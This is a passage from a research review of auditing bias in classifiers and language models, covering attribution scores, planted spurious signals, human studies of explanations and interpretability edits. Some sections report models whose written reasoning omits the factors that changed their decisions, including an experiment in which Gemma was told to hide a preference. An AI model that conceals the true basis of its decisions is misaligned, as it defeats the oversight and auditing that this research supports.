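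GPT-OSS-120B did better. The predictions it flagged had an average unfairness close to that of the predictions flagged by gradient scores, but they accounted for only 17 per cent of the total unfairness. Part of the difference arises because the word-score method always flags half of the predictions, while the judge can flag any number.

The judges in the yes-or-no test also lacked the list of race words that the gradient method used. But the five-word test used the same list and still separated the predictions much less clearly. Both judges are small or mid-sized models from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

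Judges can also make the opposite error and call unbiased content biased. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave older language models questions with unbiased answers and enough background information to settle them. Llama 2 7B Chat called more than 90 per cent of this content biased. The researchers suggest that such models react to words associated with bias even when the answer follows from the facts.

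### Bias without a group word

To check a classifier this way, an auditor needs a list of words that name the group and texts that contain them. The list does not have to be complete. When Wang and colleagues scored only five pronouns instead of 222 words for each gender, the fairness correlations hardly changed. But an auditor with such a list can usually swap the words and measure the effect directly, as outside auditors did with commercial moderation services.

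Word scores may work better than swaps for words without an obvious counterpart, such as "synagogue", or where a swap would produce nonsense. The study cannot show how well word scores work in those cases, because it used swaps to decide which predictions were unfair.

Balkır and colleagues had raised a related objection. Most explanations describe one prediction at a time, so an auditor has to decide which biases to look for before choosing examples, and may not know how far a finding applies to other texts. Wang and colleagues largely solved the second problem by scoring thousands of predictions automatically, but an auditor using their method still has to decide in advance which biases to look for.

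Dialect bias is harder to detect because a tweet in African American English may contain no word that names a group, and so no such word to score. An explanation could still highlight the expressions that raised the toxicity score, but the auditor would have to recognise them as features of the dialect. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Someone unfamiliar with such uses may see a highlighted slur as a good reason for the decision. Wang and colleagues excluded cases of this kind when they removed comments with insulting references to groups.

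People have similar trouble with proxies. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. A chart of how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, participants who saw the chart predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than those who did not. Among participants who saw the university, those with the chart treated women more fairly after the researchers told them that the model was biased. The study used tables of loan data, where each feature has a clear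 name. Proxies in a biography may be harder to spot because they can be spread over many ordinary words.

Brandl and colleagues tested for both obvious and hidden dependence on gender in biographies. They first trained RoBERTa on data in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon was a man. The model then failed to recognise any male nurses, and word scores clearly showed its reliance on words such as "she" and "Mrs". A second experiment used a more realistic mix of men and women but replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones. The resulting model had a performance gap of 4.2 points between men and women, compared with 2.0 points for the ordinary model. The difference may be partly chance, because the test set had only 1,000 biographies. But an auditor looking for high scores on "she" would have found none in the model with the larger gap, because the pronouns had been replaced.

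Some disparities cannot be traced to words. Balkır and colleagues cite evidence that a training technique for protecting people's privacy lowers accuracy more for underrepresented groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with explanations that language models write about decisions on applicants, employees and students. The explanations were often less faithful for women and younger employees, but changing the stated gender or age made little difference because the disparity came from other facts about these people.

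The deeper disagreement is about what counts as fair. Balkır and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness, which is about how a model reaches a decision, from outcome fairness, which is about the results for each group. A procedurally fair system for sorting CVs would consider only skills, while one with fair outcomes might recognise qualified men and women equally often. Word scores mainly help assess procedural fairness, because they can show whether a model ignores the words that name a group. Even when it does, error rates can still differ between groups, as Chen and colleagues found for gender.

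BERT's results on comments about race illustrate the conflict. When Wang and colleagues added copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, average individual unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in the share of harmless comments it flagged rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points. The model trained with the swapped copies would still have looked fairer on a swap test, and on any word score that agreed with that test.

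## Whether people find shortcuts by reading explanations

Bastings and colleagues tested whether a method ranks a known cue first. Auditing a real classifier is harder because the auditor has to notice a shortcut that nobody has pointed out.

### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

The most direct test of this problem used images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its X-rays. They ask whether explanations could reveal this.

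Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the network then assigned to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85 per cent, and "normal" if it was below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

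They first examined heatmaps, which score the parts of an image in the way that attribution scores words. To compare heatmaps, they used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. They calculated three main measures:

- Known signal: how closely a spurious network's heatmap for an image with the signal matches an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
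- Cause for concern: how closely the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks match on images without the signal. Someone who doesn't know about the signal may see only such images, so a high value means the heatmaps give little warning.
- False alarm: how closely the two networks' heatmaps match on images with the signal. A high value means that a heatmap may implicate the signal even when the network ignores it.

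These are the results for the X-rays of hands:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
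| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network. All four methods located the tag reasonably well, but none located the blur. Guided backpropagation located the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms.

The false alarms were worst for the dog photographs. Normal networks ignored the tag, but their heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal heatmap for the tag. The range for spurious networks was 0.71 to 0.88, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the network used it.

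The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks differed on ordinary images. But the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Two normal networks might also produce different heatmaps, so a difference might not point to a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that show the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept, and TCAV measures how the class score changes along it. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with few false alarms, but it was less reliable for the blur. Scores for legitimate concepts, such as parts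 of the hand, did not reveal that a network relied on something else. A related method picks out concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

Influential training examples had a similar limitation. For a test image with the tag, a spurious network's most influential examples tended to have the tag too, but the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the examples shared. A common check measures the share of influential examples that come from the test image's own class. This share rose when a network used the shortcut, which could make a defective network look better.

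#### The test with 200 people

To learn how people would interpret these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned a random subset of participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

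| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious, lowering the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is neither approval nor rejection. But influential examples lowered the normal model's rating by just as much.

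All this evidence comes from images. A highlighted word is probably easier to interpret than a patch of a heatmap, so some text shortcuts may be easier to find. Others, such as a long hypothesis or many shared words, resemble the blur because they have no location that an explanation could highlight.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people notice. They replaced the human reader with a detector, a classifier that sees an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. If the detector is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

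ℓ = 1 − D(S, N),

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations from spurious networks, S, and those from normal ones, N. The divergence is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the detectors were not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, with 50 per cent as chance.

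The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the detector on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30.

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
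| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the detector was at least 98 per cent accurate even when the heatmaps came from images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would find nothing in these heatmaps to suggest a shortcut.

They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. The detector separated the two much more clearly, with 51 per cent accuracy for noise and 82 per cent for the perfect heatmaps. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no structural similarity between random images, so this criticism may depend on how the heatmaps are scaled.

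The reply answers only part of the original question. It shows that the explanations contained information about the shortcut, but each detector was trained on 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal. An auditor would need to know the signal to train such networks, and could then test for it more simply by adding it to some test images and checking whether the predictions change. The detector might also have responded to side effects of training on altered images rather than to the shortcut itself. To help with unknown shortcuts, a detector trained on some signals would have to detect others that were absent from its training.

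### Highlighted words in biographies and online comments

People can recognise that a text classifier uses gender and still not know which of its predictions are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether biographies from the *Bias in Bios* dataset described professors or teachers. Each participant read the same 14 biographies and classifier recommendations, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Eight of the recommendations were right. The other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

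One of the three groups saw no explanations. The second saw LIME highlights from a classifier that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlights from a classifier that used words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". Both classifiers were logistic regressions, chosen so that the highlights would be faithful.

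On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the classifier that used job words an average fairness rating of 3.5, and the one that used gendered words 2.5. They also rejected more recommendations when they saw gendered words highlighted. Across both groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who gave the highest.

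However, they rejected correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent without highlights, 56.9 per cent with job words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57 per cent.

The highlights did change who was affected by the mistakes. Without them, participants mistook 41.3 per cent of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of the male professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, because participants made the mistake less often for women and more often for men. Highlighting job words widened the gap. Recruiters might welcome the more equal error rates, even though participants did not get better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

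The result for job words is more worrying for an auditor, because that classifier made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes as the other, yet its highlights looked reasonable and people trusted it more. The task was unusually hard because Schoeffer and colleagues avoided biographies that were easy for the classifiers and chose many that the classifiers misclassified. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real classifier might use job words in one biography and gendered words in the next.

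*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) found much the same for content moderation. Participants judged whether social media posts were toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Explanations had no significant effect on how accurate participants were or how often they agreed with the model. The explanations did make the task less demanding and somewhat changed which mistakes participants made.

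A different kind of explanation did help moderators. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people a written description of the social bias that a post implied. On difficult toxic posts, descriptions by experts improved performance by 7.2 per cent, and machine-written ones by 2.4 per cent. Because these descriptions explain the post rather than the classifier, they can help a moderator recognise subtle abuse but don't show why a model missed it.

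### Telling people that the model is biased

If people often fail to find a bias themselves, a developer could tell them about it. Goyal and colleagues tried this in their loan experiment, where a chart of each feature's contribution had exposed a bias that worked through gender but not one that worked through the applicant's university. Participants' comments suggest why the university bias was harder to recognise. When the chart showed that a women's college counted against an applicant, some concluded that the applicant had not gone to a good college, rather than that the model was biased.

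After ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Some participants also saw which universities were associated with women. In the university version, people who received both pieces of information without charts rated the model as less fair but did not treat women more fairly. People who had the charts did treat women more fairly, even if they had not learned which universities were associated with women.

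This improvement only offset the harm the charts had done. Participants who had both charts and information about the bias recognised the unfairness more often than those who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. Some continued to defer to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

A newer study reports a better result, but its design makes the result hard to trust. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. The order varied between participants. The profiles came from US criminal records, which the researchers altered so that reoffending was equally common in every group. They simulated the recommendations and the charts,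 and half of the recommendations were wrong.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring which group had the higher accuracy. The last row of the table, calculated separately, shows the average difference that chance alone would produce if an unbiased person got 60 per cent of the decisions right.

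| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gaps shrank as Daish and colleagues report, but participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone. A single lucky guess changes a person's accuracy for a racial group by 25 percentage points when they judge four candidates from that group, but by about 6 when they judge 16. Since overall accuracy was close to 60 per cent in all three conditions, chance can account for the whole decline in the gaps. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the last row of the table suggests that they do.

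Other results show little sign of a large effect. Participants agreed with 57 per cent of the recommendations when they had the charts and 59 per cent when they did not, a difference that was not significant. The charts also lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. The charts showed the size and direction of the bias, so participants did not have to find it themselves.

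### Summaries and comparisons between models

People may do better with information about a model's general behaviour than with explanations of single predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. They practised with highlighted words and were then tested without them. For a simple linear classifier, seeing the weight of each word during practice helped. For a classifier based on BERT, highlights that explained individual predictions did not help, but word weights for the whole model did. The researchers obtained these weights by training a linear classifier to imitate the BERT classifier. Such an imitation can miss anything that depends on combinations of words, but it gives people a rule they can apply to new texts.

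Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *NOMATTERXAI*, also report a favourable result with summaries. Their method changes words that seem irrelevant to a prediction, such as "she" to "he", and looks for versions of the text that leave the prediction unchanged. To test whether this helps people judge fairness, they swapped the gender words in 500 online comments and summarised the results for each of three toxicity classifiers in one sentence, which gave the percentage of cases in which the classifier's decision stayed the same.

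Each participant read the sentences for two classifiers and chose the one they thought was less biased. The three classifiers had measured gender biases of 0.7, 5.5 and 17.1 per cent. Participants did better than chance on all three pairs. The evidence was weakest for the pair that differed most (p = 0.026) and strongest for the pair that differed least (p < 0.001), so a larger difference in bias did not make the choice easier.

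This was a much simpler task than finding a shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues had already chosen to test for gender bias, swapped the words and counted the results, so participants only had to compare two percentages. They also discarded 29 of the 149 responses because the person had spent too little time or had failed a question about what counts as gender bias. The study shows that people who understand the question can use the result of a swap test, but not that they could have found the bias by reading highlighted words.

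Human review therefore seems to work best when someone already suspects a specific cue, the cue is visible, and people can compare models or see a summary of many predictions. An auditor can create some of these conditions. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the score for the class that the cue is thought to favour. For a toxicity classifier, this means reading explanations of the "toxic" score for harmless comments that contain "gay", which may be rare in a random sample. The auditor should then swap the word to check that it changes the score, because some explanations also highlight cues that don't affect the model's output.

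## Audits that use a model's written reasoning or internal features

When a large language model classifies a text, it can write out its reasoning before it gives the label. An auditor can then read the stated reason for a decision, such as an applicant's debts when a loan application is rejected, without calculating word scores. Written reasoning can also mention things highlighted words cannot show, such as the tone of an application. But the model may leave out whatever changed its decision, so some researchers examine its internal features instead.

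### Reasoning that omits the cause

An early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit information that affected its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the example of a hint in a multiple-choice question, which can shift a model's answers even if the reasoning never mentions it. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through it. If a misleading hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning almost unchanged, the hint has apparently influenced the answer more directly.

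Some models report such hints more often than others. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions. When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model without this training did so 7 per cent of the time.

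*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so the omission is not conclusive evidence of unfaithfulness. For instance, a hint might change how a model weighs the evidence, and the model might report that weighing accurately. Mentioning the hint is not conclusive evidence of faithfulness either, because the model may bring it up only while checking an answer it has already reached. But an auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of bias will miss any factor the model leaves out, whatever the reason.

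### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found such omissions in hiring decisions. They changed the names on 111 IT workers' résumés to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates, then had language models decide whom to interview and told them not to discriminate. With short prompts, the interview rates for the different groups were almost the same.

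The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. For Mistral Small, a model with downloadable parameters, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever a gap emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

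Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, using its built-in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never cited a demographic factor.

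### Searching for uncited factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the choice of factors in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it systematically changes a model's decisions, fairly or not, but rarely appears among the model's stated reasons.

The study used 1,336 résumés for hiring, 2,500 applications for loan approval and 1,500 applications for university admissions. Its seven models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

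For each task, a language model read 30 varied inputs, but none of the decisions, and proposed factors that might sway a biased evaluator. Another language model then wrote two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. To test gender, for example, it might change "Neil" to "Neila". Unlike the cues in UNMASK, these factors did not have to be expressible as code.

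A third model checked samples of the pairs for other differences, and Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 235 of 556 factors as a result. For example, they dropped résumé length because the shortened résumés had also lost the candidates' achievements. They also dropped any factor that the tested model cited in more than 30 per cent of its responses to the original inputs.

#### Testing whether a factor changes decisions

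The tested model made a decision on both versions of each input, and Arcuschin and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the pairs. Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés with and without the words "Fluent in Spanish":

| | Invited without Spanish | Rejected without Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Invited with Spanish | 400 | 55 |
| Rejected with Spanish | 20 | 525 |

Spanish raises the interview rate from 42 to 45.5 per cent, an effect of 3.5 points. The test uses only the 75 pairs in which the decision changed. If Spanish made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

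χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (55 − 20)² / 75 = 16.3,

which gives a p-value of about 0.00005. With 255 changes in one direction and 220 in the other, the effect would still be 3.5 points, but χ² would be only 2.6 and p about 0.11.

Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for multiple tests by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors tested. With 90 factors, the threshold is about 0.0006, and the first result in the example still passes. They tested the factors on growing samples and stopped early when the evidence was strong or a significant result had become very unlikely. This reduced computation by about a third.

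Finally, a language model read the reasoning for the pairs in which the decision had changed. Spanish would count as an unverbalised bias if the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs, for example in 9 of the 75 (12 per cent). Saying that Spanish was "not a factor" also counts as citing it, but merely repeating that the candidate speaks Spanish does not. The language model's judgements agreed with those of human annotators on 84 of 100 examples.

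#### What the search found

The search found 52 unverbalised biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points and a range of 1.5 to 6.0. Many of them overlap, since the list for hiring alone includes six versions of gender. These are some of the results:

| Task | Model | Favoured | Effect (points) | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religions | 3.7 | 12.4% |
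| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Good English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish speakers | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women | 4.3 | 10.9% |

In one loan application, Arcuschin and colleagues changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version over the applicant's debts relative to income and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Another application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model treated this income as a sign of possible fraud when he was described as Caucasian, and as a strength when he was described as African American.

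A single pair like this is weak evidence, because the decision might have changed by chance, and the same problem affects the citation rates. For religion, the published effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these changes may have had nothing to do with religion, so the model would have had no reason to cite it. The 12.4 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often the model cited religion when it affected the decision. The evidence of omission is stronger for ethnicity, where about 120 of 150 changes favoured the minority and the model almost never mentioned ethnicity.

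Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the published 95 per cent confidence intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. A third of the intervals include zero, which makes the effects look less certain than they are.

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race, ethnicity and religion favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. They used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the direction of the effects might differ for other occupations.

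The Spanish result may reflect ethnicity more than language skills. In a follow-up with 200 pairs per model, Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had little effect. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

#### Factors that the models did cite

The models cited many other influential factors. Living near the job raised interview rates by 20 points in one case, and the model cited location every time. Good English affected some models' loan decisions without appearing in their reasoning. In a hiring test, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79 per cent of responses. An audit of written reasoning can therefore work for one task and fail for another, even when the factor is the same. Earlier research described in *Lie to Me* (2026) also found that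 faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task.

Grok's responses mentioned demographic factors most often. In admissions, 67.5 per cent of its original responses cited race, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, and some counted minority status in an applicant's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues found no unverbalised biases in Grok's admissions decisions. But they had excluded race before measuring its effect, so this result doesn't show whether race influenced Grok less than it influenced other models.

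Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B with a model built from the same base but without its reasoning training. On the loan task, both models cited 97 per cent of the factors that influenced their decisions, and each had three unverbalised biases. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise and report a hint from a professor more easily than a bias absorbed in training. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one task, but it is a reason not to assume that Chua and Evans's result applies to social bias.

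#### How reliable the search is

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. They told it to hide the preference in 40 cases and to be open about it in another 40. The search found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed six because the checker mistook related terms for citations. But in the hidden cases the researchers had told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so those biases were probably much easier to detect than a natural effect of 3 points.

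Repeating the search can produce different results. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a bias for ethnic minorities only twice. The search also cannot test a factor that the first language model never proposes, so finding no bias does not rule it out.

### Removing gender from a classifier's internal features

Researchers can bypass written reasoning by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite each activation x as a sum of features:

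x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the features don't capture. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. For example, one feature might respond mainly to words about women.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies from *Bias in Bios*, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either occupation or gender. To find the features it used, they estimated how its loss would change if each feature were set to zero:

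effect of feature i = loss(x with fᵢ = 0) − loss(x).

The influential features and the connections between them form a sparse feature circuit, which in this case had 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to occupation. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

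| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Before the removal, the classifier's output matched gender more often than occupation. Afterwards, it matched gender close to 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. The retraining used the original biased data, so the method needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

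A much simpler method worked about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a classifier trained on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted reached 93.7 per cent accuracy and 89.2 per cent worst-group accuracy. That classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia than Marks and colleagues had used. With their layer, accuracy was 86.5 per cent.

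Someone replying to the same post accepts the criticism but points out that inspecting features can reveal a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words only works if the auditor already knows which ones matter. This is the main potential advantage for an audit, but Marks and colleagues did not test it, because they had created the link with gender themselves. A harder test would use biographies without explicit gender words, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that gender gaps remained.

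The labels attached to features are also human guesses. A feature that seems to represent women in the examples a researcher reads may respond to something else in other texts, or to both gender and nursing. Removing it could then destroy useful information. In Pythia, ε(x), the part the autoencoders miss, accounts for 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in activations. Most outside auditors of commercial models cannot access activations or gradients.

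How researchers select features matters too. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from Gemma 2 9B, choosing them either by estimated effect on the output or by correlation with a demographic group. Removing features chosen by effect reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognising demographics from names. Choosing by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

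### Editing internal directions in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks used a simpler internal method to reduce the gaps in their hiring experiment. They ran models on artificial texts about different groups, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction u for gender and another for race. They then changed each activation v to

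v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the average position is 4 for texts about women and 2 for texts about men, so b is 3. After the edit, every activation has position 3, and the model can no longer tell the groups apart along that direction.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. After the edit, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

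The edit also worked when the résumés did not name a group. The models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this gap even though its race direction came from other texts. This is good evidence that the models were using the colleges as proxies for race and not just as signs of prestige.

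### Internal differences without a visible effect

An internal association does not always lead to different decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations represented a person as an expert. They used a direction in the activations, which they found by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Pushing the activations of Llama 3 8B away from expertise lowered its hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent, so the direction could affect decisions.

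In the hiring task, the expertise scores differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates showed no significant difference. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate bias. Their test of behaviour may instead have been too small to detect a difference. It used 111 résumés, so a gap of 3 points would mean a different decision on about three of them. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that, if a fifth of the decisions change, even 200 pairs can reliably reveal only gaps of about 9 points or more.

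The expertise score also predicts a model's decisions imperfectly. Llama 3 8B often gave higher scores to the candidates it rejected than to those it accepted, apparently because it relied more on qualities such as teamwork. A difference in the score is therefore a reason to test the model's decisions more closely, but it is not by itself evidence of discrimination.

A model may also refuse to answer questions that would reveal a bias. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a…*, avoided this problem by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. They took 1,000 hostile statements, such as one about controlling the world, and replaced the group's name with a blank. For each group that could fill the blank, they used SHAP to calculate how much the other words raised its probability. They converted the results into scores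 that add up to 1. If B(g) is the average score of group g among n groups, the overall bias is

Σ_g B(g) ln(n × B(g)),

which is zero when all the groups have the same score.

Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five open models tested. Newer models were not always less biased. For example, Gemma 2 showed more antisemitic and Islamophobic bias than Gemma. The overall scores from two separate sources of statements were closely correlated (0.90), although this is based on only five models.

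These scores may partly measure knowledge of prejudice. A model that has learned which groups are the usual targets of a slander will associate the two, whether or not it treats those groups worse. When Dutta and colleagues checked the method, the word "Holocaust" was most strongly associated with Jews, which reflects history.
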